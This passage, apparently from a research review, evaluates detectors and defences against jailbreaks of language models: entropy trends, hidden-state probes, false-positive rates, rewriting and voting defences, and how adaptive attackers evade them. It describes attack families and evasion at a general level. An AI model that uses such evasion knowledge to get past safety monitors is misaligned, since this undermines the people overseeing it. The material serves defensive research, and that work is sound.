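The activations of one token at one layer are also called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ of token $t$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the model had stopped there:

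$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U h_t^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Softmax is the usual way to convert logits to probabilities, and token entropy is calculated from those probabilities as before. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "oven", "pan" and "kitchen", and that after "Bake the bread in a hot" a middle layer gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. If a later layer gives logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "oven" rises to 0.94 and the entropy falls to 0.27 nats.

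These distributions are approximate because the matrix is meant for hidden states from the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently.

### Entropy trends across the prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* applies the logit lens to every token of the prompt, at eight layers spread through the model. At each position, the entropy measures the uncertainty in the layer's prediction of the next prompt token, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. The researchers expected harmful prompts to make entropy drift steadily in one direction, even if its average level stayed about the same.

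They measured the drift in several ways, including Kendall's tau and monotonicity. Kendall's tau compares every pair of positions. For $n$ entropy values,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Monotonicity, as the main text defines it, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the expected direction.

In the sequence 5.0, 4.2, 4.6, 3.1, 2.8, only one of the ten pairs rises (4.2 and 4.6), so tau is (1 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.8. Three of the four steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. The sequence 1.0, 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 has the same monotonicity, but its tau is only −0.2 because the first value is lower than all the others.

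The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B on three collections of harmful requests. They paired these first with everyday harmless prompts from two collections, and then with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones. As noted earlier, they scored each model in its own direction, which was upward only for Gemma. The table gives the mean AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model:

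| Harmless prompts | Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Everyday | Kendall's tau | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Resembling harmful ones | Monotonicity | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Resembling harmful ones | Kendall's tau | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

With everyday prompts, the trend was usually clearer in the middle layers than at the output. Gemma's AUROC for tau dropped from 0.796 to 0.458 at the final layer, while Qwen's barely changed (0.752 to 0.743). The researchers reported the 69% layer because it did best on average in these same tests, so the scores may be slightly too high.

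They also concluded that trends matter more than simple summaries such as the mean or the maximum, but their full results are less clear. On Llama, the maximum entropy at the first layer had an AUROC of 0.930, almost as high as monotonicity in the middle of the model. On Gemma, the maximum at the 69% layer reached 0.842, better than either measure in the table. At the first layer, the model has hardly begun to combine the words of the prompt, so much of the difference between the collections may lie in their vocabulary or length.

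### What the trend might be measuring

These results provide little evidence about obfuscation. The harmful collections, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist largely of plain requests, and the researchers did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which have been pre-trained but not safety-trained. They had not learned to refuse, so their entropy trends can't reflect uncertainty about whether to refuse.

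Prompt length is a possible explanation. The paper's appendix defines monotonicity differently from the main text, using the size of the entropy changes instead of the number of steps. The reported scores seem to follow the appendix. One 11-word prompt has a score of 0.297, which is not a possible share of ten or so steps. If $D$ is the sum of all the falls and $U$ the sum of all the rises, the downward score under this definition is

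$$\frac{D}{D+U} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H_1 - H_n}{2(D+U)}.$$

In the first example above, the falls add up to 2.6 nats and the only rise is 0.4, so the score is 0.87.

The difference between the first and last entropy values, $H_1 - H_n$, can't exceed the maximum entropy, but the total movement, $D+U$, grows with every token. Suppose entropy falls by 4 nats overall and changes by an average of 1 nat per step. A prompt with 10 steps scores 0.70, but one with 100 steps scores 0.52. Short harmful requests would therefore tend to score higher than long harmless ones, even if the model processed both the same way. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy, but they leave a comparison with length alone for future work.

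Length might also explain why AUROC fell so far below 0.5 with the JailbreakBench prompts. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would bring AUROC down only to about 0.5. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen, which means the harmless prompts nearly always had the stronger downward trend. This could happen if the harmless prompts were shorter, and the four JailbreakBench prompts printed in the paper have only 8 to 11 words each. Some labels are also debatable, since one of those four prompts is labeled harmless but reads like a request for a phishing email.

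### Reading hidden states directly

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. The simplest kind gives each number in the hidden state $h$ a weight and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction, much like the refusal direction described earlier, but training chooses it to separate labelled prompts.

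Liu, He and colleagues presented a detector called Sentinel in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer, picked a few layers whose probes did well but reacted differently to reworded prompts, and trained a final classifier on those layers together. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

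The training data were narrow, consisting of 1,000 harmful prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 sentences about happy home life. Sentinel's accuracy was between 88% and 99.5% across six models on three collections of harmful prompts written mostly for image generators. On a mixed collection that included tweets, accuracy was about 84%, but AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78 in the main results.

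Sentinel's 84% accuracy on the mixed collection is no better than flagging every prompt would have achieved. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the prompts were harmful, and that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, Sentinel caught 5% to 26% of the harmful prompts. It probably flagged so many harmless prompts because its harmless training examples were all about home life, while those in the mixed collection included tweets.

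This also makes the results under attack hard to interpret. Sentinel flagged 91% of a collection of jailbreak prompts, compared with 67% to 72% for three other detectors that use a model's internals. Liu and colleagues also added phrases that reframed harmful requests, for example as fiction or art. Some of these phrases cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. They concluded that these layers still carry signs of harm when a model fails to refuse. That may be right, but a detector that flags most unfamiliar text would also catch most reworded attacks. Against an attacker with full access to the detector, a single-layer version failed every time and the combined version failed in up to 58% of cases.

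Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained on labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts from a public collection. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way table with entries $x_{ntd}$, for prompt $n$, token position $t$ and activation number $d$. They then approximated the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

$$x_{ntd} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{dr}.$$

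This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, $a_{n1}$ to $a_{n20}$, which go to a small classifier. The method gave high F1 scores on all eight models tested, often from the early layers. Three of the eight were base models, so the classifier can't have depended on safety training. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, which have a distinctive form. None were attacks generated by optimisation programs.

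Kadali and Papalexakis also used the signal to interrupt attacks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been modified not to refuse requests, and skipped any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 then failed to get a harmful answer, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal answer. They counted garbled output as a successful defence and did not report how many of the jailbreaks worked without the intervention, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

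### Probes and look-alike prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested directly whether probes detect harm or wording. They trained probes to separate harmful collections from everyday instructions, then tried them on other collections. They also had a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a dangerous request might become a question about making bread. Finally, they paraphrased these harmless copies. The table shows the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified correctly:

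| Harmful prompts used in training | Test prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Other prompts from the training collections | 99.5% |
| BeaverTails | Harmless prompts from a new collection | 86.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful prompts from AdvBench | 41.7% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful prompts from HarmBench | 29.0% |
| AdvBench | Harmless copies of AdvBench prompts | 20.6% |
| AdvBench | The same copies, paraphrased | 96.0% |

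Across all the models, probes flagged between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from new collections, and correctly passed only 8% to 37% of the harmless copies. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original collections, so a high score there doesn't require understanding of harm. Results were similar across layers, and between base and chat models.

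Paraphrasing changed how the probe classified the harmless copies, even though their meaning stayed the same. Fluent rewording might also cause the probe to miss a harmful request, but Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the harmful originals.

The models were much better than the probes at telling the two apart. When Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on four of the same collections. The information was therefore available to the models, but the probes did not extract it.

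David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make that information easier to read. After the user's message, they added a short instruction telling the model to classify the message, and they applied the probe at the end of that instruction. The service then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the answer. They tested three models on 13 collections of attacks and ordinary conversations, always leaving the test collection out of the training data.

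The instruction raised average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and 0.006 on Qwen, whose probe was already close to the maximum. Asking for the label "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin therefore attribute the gain more to the act of classifying than to the named categories, and they don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

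Their probes generalized better to new collections than those of Wang and colleagues. On HarmBench, Llama's AUROC was about 0.81 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. More varied training data probably helped. The two studies also used different measures. A probe can have a high AUROC because it ranks most harmful prompts above harmless ones, and still classify many of them wrongly if its threshold doesn't suit the new collection.

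According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos also reduce detection by probes that read a single position, but reading after a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens restores nearly all of the loss.

### Whether entropy adds anything to a probe

In principle, entropy from the logit lens can't add information to a complete set of hidden states, because it is calculated from them. If $y$ is the label of a prompt, $h$ its hidden states at every position and $H$ the resulting entropies, then

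$$I(y;\, h, H) = I(y;\, h).$$

Entropy could still help in practice. Many probes use only the last token, whereas an entropy trend uses the whole prompt. A small probe may also fail to learn a calculation that involves the whole vocabulary. An entropy trend needs labelled data only to find its direction, so it is less likely to overfit the training set.

None of the studies above tested this directly. *What Intermediate Layers Know* lists a comparison with hidden-state probes as future work, and none of the probe studies included entropy. Scores can't be compared across the studies because they come from different prompts and often from different measures.

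The failures on look-alike prompts suggest that combining the two signals may not help much. If both respond to the form or length of a request, they will tend to raise the same false alarms. A test could train one probe with the entropy trend as an extra input and one without it, then compare them on new collections. It would need the four groups of prompts proposed earlier, with the harmful and harmless ones matched in length and phrasing.

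## How would an uncertainty detector fare in real use?

Researchers usually test a detector on similar numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. Ordinary users send far more harmless prompts than attacks, so a detector that looks accurate in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use. At SENTRY's threshold, nearly all alarms would be false. Error rates also depend on who is writing, which model is answering and whether the attacker knows about the detector.

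### False alarms when attacks are rare

SENTRY's threshold flags about 25% of harmless prompts by design. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and SENTRY catches all 100. It also flags a quarter of the other 9,900, or 2,475, so only 3.9% of its alarms are real. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts are attacks, that share falls to 0.4%.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

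$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Precision is 50% when $f = \pi r/(1-\pi)$. The table shows the highest false-positive rate at which at least half of all alarms would be real:

| Share of prompts that are attacks | If the detector catches all attacks | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The real share of attacks is uncertain. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found toxic user messages in about 5% of 2.2 million chatbot conversations. That figure includes ordinary rudeness and conversations from two hacker conferences, but it leaves out any obfuscated request that the toxicity classifiers failed to recognise.

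Services that block flagged prompts also have to limit how many legitimate users they turn away. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic's earlier classifiers were less viable because they refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The final version refuses 0.05%, and SENTRY's rate is 500 times as high.

Only a large test can show that a false-positive rate is this low. If a detector flags none of $n$ harmless prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 or 200 harmless prompts in their main tests, and even no false alarms on 200 would be compatible with a rate of 1.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. SPD came close on Llama 2, with one false alarm in 2,400 prompts, but its false-positive rate on Vicuna was 11.8%.

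### AUROC at low false-positive rates

AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df.$$

False positive rates from 0 to 0.01, the range that matters to a working service, contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. If every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks.

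Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a very similar case in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors that use a model's internals, along with windowed perplexity, against 12 families of attack on four open chat models. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. It had an AUROC of 0.942 against one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2. It caught 11% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, and all of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

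The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the 12 families. The last two columns show the share of attacks caught when the threshold was meant to flag 5% or 1% of harmless prompts:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
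| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, windowed perplexity caught nearly as many attacks as MTK, despite a far lower AUROC, because it detected certain suffixes very well. The linear probe caught 41.6% of attacks, the best result for any internal detector on any of the four models. If it flagged exactly 1% of harmless prompts, and 1% of all prompts were attacks, about 30% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

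None of the four internal detectors measures uncertainty about the answer, so these rates don't apply directly to SENTRY or FJD. But FJD's main results are AUROCs, and SENTRY's come from a threshold that flags a quarter of harmless prompts. Neither set of results shows how many attacks the detector would catch if it flagged only 1% of harmless prompts.

Real attacks may also be less distinctive than the ones in these tests. Creo and colleagues measured how predictable users' messages were to a small language model, and found a negligible difference between toxic conversations and normal ones. They used Cliff's delta, $\delta$, which is related to AUROC by

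$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+\delta}{2}.$$

They call a difference negligible if $\delta$ is between −0.15 and 0.15, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.425 and 0.575. But most toxic messages are probably not obfuscated, so the result applies more to harmful traffic in general than to obfuscation.

### Who gets flagged

A low overall false-positive rate can conceal a high rate for a small group. If group $g$ sends a share $w_g$ of the harmless prompts and has a false-positive rate $f_g$, the overall rate is

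$$f = \sum_g w_g f_g.$$

Suppose second-language writers send 5% of all harmless prompts, and a detector flags 10% of their harmless prompts but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false alarm rate would look acceptable at just under 1%, even though second-language writers would face 20 times the risk of a false alarm and their prompts would account for about half of all false alarms.

Detectors flag real users' prompts more often than the tidy prompts in many test collections. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied the same thresholds to real users' prompts. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model, and windowed perplexity flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. GradSafe's average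 detection rate on Mistral fell from 75% to 35%.

Even real prompts differ from one collection to another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over imperfectly between two collections of real prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat, though more reliably than thresholds set on Dolly did.

SENTRY's threshold also depends on which harmless prompts the operator chooses. For Llama 3 8B, Rubenbauer and colleagues got a threshold of 0.21 from 50 prompts written by a language model, and 0.34 from about 2,000 prompts in a public collection. They consider the smaller sample a fair guide to the larger one, but a threshold of 0.21 would flag roughly half of the larger collection, while 0.34 would miss about a quarter of the attacks on this model. Part of the difference between the thresholds may come from harmful prompts left in the larger collection, since the prompts were sorted by keyword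 search.

SENTRY seems to raise many false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Rubenbauer and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.7 on XSTest, a collection that includes such questions. They present these figures as evidence that SENTRY protects the model's helpfulness, so recall probably means the share of harmless prompts that it let through. If so, it flagged the other 30%. Their F1 scores for Llama 3 8B on 600 prompts based on XSTest fit this reading, because they imply about 90 mistakes, nearly all of them prompts that SENTRY wrongly flagged.

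The subject and type of request matter too. SPD flagged two-thirds of programming tasks on Vicuna until Candogan and colleagues added some to SPD's training data. Harmless creative requests could also be flagged. The answer to "At what temperature does water boil?" has few natural openings, but a story about a baker could begin in hundreds of ways, so its first tokens would be uncertain even though the request is harmless. SENTRY's 50 harmless prompts included creative ones, but the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

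There is hardly any evidence on how language and dialect affect detection. Rubenbauer and colleagues warn that SENTRY may work less well in languages with little text online, but they did not test this, and they give no results for dialects or second-language writers. The likely weak point is SENTRY's importance weights, which come from an English-language package that would have no useful entry for most Swahili words.

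Tehabsim and colleagues included harmful requests translated into Zulu. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, MTK caught 75% of these requests on Llama 3 but only 3% on Llama 2. The researchers included no matching set of harmless requests in Zulu. A service that lowered its threshold to catch more of these attacks might also flag harmless Zulu requests, such as how to bake bread.

### Attackers who adapt

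The catch rates above are for attackers who weren't trying to avoid the detector. Rubenbauer and colleagues list this among SENTRY's limitations and acknowledge that someone who understood the method could write prompts that keep the model's uncertainty low.

In the test of FJD described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that the detector did no better than guessing against attacks built with full access to both the model and the detector. Attacks built on other models weakened it far less. They therefore suggest hiding the detector from attackers, and describe robust detection against attackers with full access as a well-known unsolved problem. Their result doesn't show how many of the adapted attacks still got a harmful answer.

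Keeping the detector secret helps a company with private model weights more than one whose service runs on a public model. Even then, an attacker can learn something from each blocked prompt. If the detector catches 90% of the versions an attacker tries, and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 gets through. The chance is probably lower for real attempts.

An attacker may also give up very little by avoiding a confidence-based detector, because a stronger attack can itself raise first-token confidence. By contrast, disguising an answer from an output classifier often makes the answer less useful.

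Detectors that use activations are also vulnerable. Tehabsim and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who knew about such a detector evaded it with inputs that changed the model's internal representations.

Defenders can add examples of a new attack to a detector, but this may make it worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with examples resembling the suffix attacks it often missed. On Llama 3, its catch rate for those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered its catch rate for the suffix attacks from 44% to 32%, and its average for the other families from 47% to under 10%.

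### Access to token probabilities

A company that runs its own model can calculate any of these scores, but one that builds on another company's model has only what the interface returns. Rubenbauer and colleagues write that most commercial interfaces, such as OpenAI's, return token probabilities, but they did not test SENTRY on one because access costs money. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to test FJD on GPT-3.5, where it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 against attacks built on other models. Biéchy and colleagues caution that token probabilities may be unavailable in production, so a developer would have to check each model.

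Partial access is enough for some methods. SENTRY needs only the probability of each token that the model chose. FJD's temperature scaling needs the whole vocabulary, because the scaled confidence is

$$C_{1,T} = \frac{p_{\max}^{1/T}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/T}}.$$

A threshold set with access to all token probabilities would not carry over to an interface that returns only a few, because small probabilities that hardly matter at a temperature of 1 can dominate the sum at a higher one. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1 and 300 others have 0.001 each, the correct confidence at a temperature of 2 is 0.08. If the interface returns only the five most likely tokens, the same calculation gives 0.87.

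### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning before their answer. The model may settle whether to refuse during the reasoning, and the first words of the answer would then look confident however uncertain the outcome was at the start. If $t$ is the reasoning and $y$ the decision to refuse or comply, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, t).$$

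Suppose half of the possible chains of reasoning lead towards refusal and half towards compliance, and the model follows its reasoning 99% of the time. Over many runs, the entropy of the decision is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. Once the reasoning in a single run is complete, the entropy is 0.06 nats. FJD would measure little uncertainty in the first word of the answer, although the model would comply about half the time.

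The probabilities in the reasoning might reveal more, but outsiders often can't see them. Biéchy and colleagues had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model. SENTRY's only test on a model that writes out its reasoning covered just the first ten tokens, which is probably too early to show a decision.

Sampling the whole process several times avoids this problem but requires generating the reasoning each time. Biéchy and colleagues compared ways to estimate uncertainty from sampled answers alone, using four reasoning models and three collections of harmless questions. In 36 comparisons, asking the model to state its confidence was never significantly better than repeating the question ten times. Rephrasing the question was significantly better than repeating it in three comparisons and significantly worse in three.

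They then altered the form of the questions with techniques borrowed from jailbreaks. This raised the entropy of the answers on all four models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 17% with the mildest technique and about 60% with each of the other two. So unusual formatting can make even a recent commercial model's answers more varied, which is encouraging for detection. But every question was harmless, so an alarm based on this signal would also flag harmless questions in odd formats.

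The experiment measured confidence in factual answers, not whether a model would refuse, and it included no attacks. SENTRY, FJD and SPD have not been tested on frontier reasoning models. The largest model used to test SENTRY had 13 billion parameters, and the only commercial models used to test FJD and SPD were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

### Thresholds over time

Attacks change after a detector goes into service. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, arranged 3,900 human-written jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts by date, from February to December 2023. When they trained a text classifier on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the miss rate to 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues caution that this works only when attacks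 change gradually, because a classifier can't learn from an entirely new kind of attack that it has mislabelled as harmless.

An uncertainty detector's performance might change differently over time, because SENTRY doesn't learn the wording of particular attacks. But its scores depend on the model, which can change even while its users behave much as before. In the conversations that Creo and colleagues followed over time, the toxicity of users' messages was generally stable, but the toxicity of the answers dropped in June 2023, which they attribute to an update of the underlying models.

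SENTRY's results show that a threshold may need to change when the model is updated. If a service set its threshold at 0.21 for Llama 3 8B and kept it after moving to Llama 3.1 8B, it would flag more than a quarter of harmless prompts, because a quarter of them score above 0.24 on the newer model. It would also flag about half of plain harmful requests, most of which the model refuses anyway. But attacks score much higher on Llama 3.1, so the service could raise the threshold to 1.0 and still catch about three-quarters of them.

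Some changes of model would be less favourable. On Vicuna, attacks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts, so no threshold that flags high scores would work well. Chen and colleagues likewise say that differences between model versions prevent FJD from performing well on all of them. An operator can easily update SENTRY's threshold because the calculation requires only harmless prompts. But the operator can't tell from those prompts whether attacks still score higher on the new model, and so also needs attacks that work on it.

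## What can a system do when the signal is high?

SENTRY would flag about a quarter of harmless prompts, so a service couldn't just block everything it flags. It could instead check flagged prompts again with a method too slow or expensive to use on every prompt. Researchers have tested several such methods, but mostly on all prompts rather than only those flagged by an uncertainty signal. Using them only on flagged prompts would cost less, but those prompts may be harder to judge than average.

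### Rewriting the prompt in plain words

The simplest defence of this kind paraphrases the prompt and has the main model answer the paraphrase, which takes one extra model call. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version from Jain and colleagues against ten kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna 13B, average attack success fell from 73% to 48%, and the time per token rose by 80%. The defence also made answers to harmless requests worse. On one benchmark, Llama 2's answers won 34% of comparisons, down from 70% without the defence.

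Most of that damage seems to be to the quality of the answers. *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same defence on Vicuna 7B. The model still answered 95.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 97.8% without the defence, but its score on a test of general usefulness fell from 6.7 to 5.8 out of 10.

Judging the rewrite before deciding what to do works better. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, have one model restate the prompt in five plainer ways. Four small language models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version. It blocks the prompt if any version reaches 6 and passes the original unchanged if every version is below 3. In between, it compares the average score of the rewrites with the score of the original:

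$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} S_i - S_0.$$

If the original scores 3.5 and the rewrites average 4.8, $\Delta$ is 1.3, which suggests that the original wording obscured some of the risk. The system then gives the main model the riskiest rewrite with a warning, because the model is more likely to refuse a harmful request when it is worded plainly. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, the system gives the model the original with a warning.

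This takes 24 scoring calls per prompt, plus at least one for the rewriting. Wang and colleagues tested it on three attacks that hide a request in a nested story, a cipher or some other context. The table shows average attack success, and refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with and without the rewriting step:

| Model | Attacks, no rewriting | Attacks, with rewriting | Refusals, no rewriting | Refusals, with rewriting |
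|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 49.3% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.5% | 0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The three attacks worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash between 15% and 53% of the time when it had no defence. The complete system raised refusals of the harmless prompts by only about two percentage points on each model.

The results may somewhat overstate how well the system works, because Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings using the same data. In a test with the cipher attack, the system refused 24% of harmless prompts with one rewrite, 8% with five and 12% with seven. This is strange, because a single rewrite that scores 6 is enough to block a prompt, so more rewrites should mean more blocking. Adding a fifth scoring model raised these refusals from 8% to 32% and made the system worse at stopping attacks.

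A service could also recalculate the uncertainty signal on the rewrite, since entropy fell when Steindl and colleagues simplified their obfuscated requests. But a low score wouldn't show that the request is safe, because a model can be very certain when it refuses a plainly worded harmful request.

### When the rewrite is wrong

The rewriting model can misread the prompt, omit something important or soften the request. If a novelist asks how a baker in her story might ruin a loaf and the rewriter drops the story, the result is "How do I ruin a loaf?", which sounds worse than the original request. Softening a harmful request is more dangerous. If the system judges the softened version and then gives the main model the original, the attack gets through undetected. Wang and colleagues instruct their rewriter not to weaken harmful aims or add new ones, but they don't report how often the rewrites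 met these requirements.

Results from Pu and colleagues suggest that softening does happen. On Vicuna, paraphrasing raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 8% to 14% in one collection and from 17% to 24% in another. The paraphrases may have replaced the alarming words that Vicuna needed to recognise the harm. The rate hardly changed on Llama 2 or Mistral.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness as a signal. One model call breaks the prompt into a structured list of its parts, a second rebuilds the prompt from the list alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If the list for "a bread recipe that is safe for someone with a nut allergy" contains only "bread recipe", the second call cannot restore the allergy, and the comparison should reveal the loss. DoubtProbe treats a serious loss as a sign of concealment. A fourth call judges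 the original prompt directly, and the system blocks the prompt if it fails either check.

The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-72B with each check alone and with both:

| Attack | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten role-play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| Rewriting by a model | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Code-like prompts | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |

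Rebuilding worked very well on code-like prompts but did almost nothing against role-play, which is fluent and comes through intact, as fluent rewording probably would too. With both checks, the system refused 1.9% of harmless prompts, up from 0.1%. The checks added only 5% to the response time because they run while the main model is answering, but the service still pays for four extra calls. When attackers could adapt their prompts to the defence, the most successful of three attack methods worked 22% of the time.

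### Changing the prompt and taking a vote

While paraphrasing tries to preserve a prompt's meaning, an older defence deliberately damages its text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that gibberish suffixes stop working when a few of their characters change. Replacing 10% of a suffix's characters at random cut attack success to below 1%. The defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each and gets an answer to every copy. It then sorts the answers into harmful and harmless, and returns one from the larger group.

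If each altered copy independently fails to produce a harmful answer with probability $a$, and $N$ is odd, the chance that the vote goes the right way is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With five copies, the vote stops the attack 94% of the time when $a = 0.8$ but only 16% of the time when $a = 0.3$, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting therefore makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. A sentence with ornate grammar remains ornate after a few typos, so most copies of a fluently reworded request may still work as attacks.

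*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) adapts the idea by using transformations that keep the request's meaning. A small trained network chooses among them. Rewriting the request brings back the risk of misreading or softening it, though one bad rewrite can't determine the outcome of the vote alone.

SmoothLLM has to generate a full answer for each copy of the prompt, and estimates of how much it harms ordinary users differ enormously. Robey and colleagues report a modest loss of performance on harmless tasks. When Yin and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-72B, it cut average attack success from 23.7% to 0.4%, but the system refused 96.4% of harmless prompts and took 14 times as long to respond. A refusal rate that high suggests a problem with the settings or the implementation, so it probably doesn't reflect how the method performs when it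 works as intended.

### Adjusting the strength of a defence

LightDefense, the system that Yang and colleagues built, changes the main model's token probabilities directly. It first compares the average probability $P_+(t)$ of each token near the start of safe answers with its probability $P_-(t)$ near the start of unsafe ones. For each of the first three tokens of a new answer, it then calculates

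$$\bar p(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(p(t) + \alpha\,[P_+(t) - P_-(t)]\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the only candidates are "Sorry", with a probability of 0.10, and "Sure", with 0.90, and that the difference in brackets is 0.5 for "Sorry" and −0.5 for "Sure". A strength of 5.4 raises the probability of "Sorry" to 99%.

To set the strength, LightDefense runs several altered versions of the prompt and measures how much the answers differ, giving an uncertainty score $U$ between 0 and 1. Unlike SENTRY, it treats low uncertainty as the sign of an attack:

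$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } U > 0.6,\\ 4e^{\,0.6-U} & \text{if } U \le 0.6.\end{cases}$$

The defence is off above 0.6. When it is on, its strength starts at 4 and reaches at most 7.3, so in practice it is closer to an on/off control than a gradual one.

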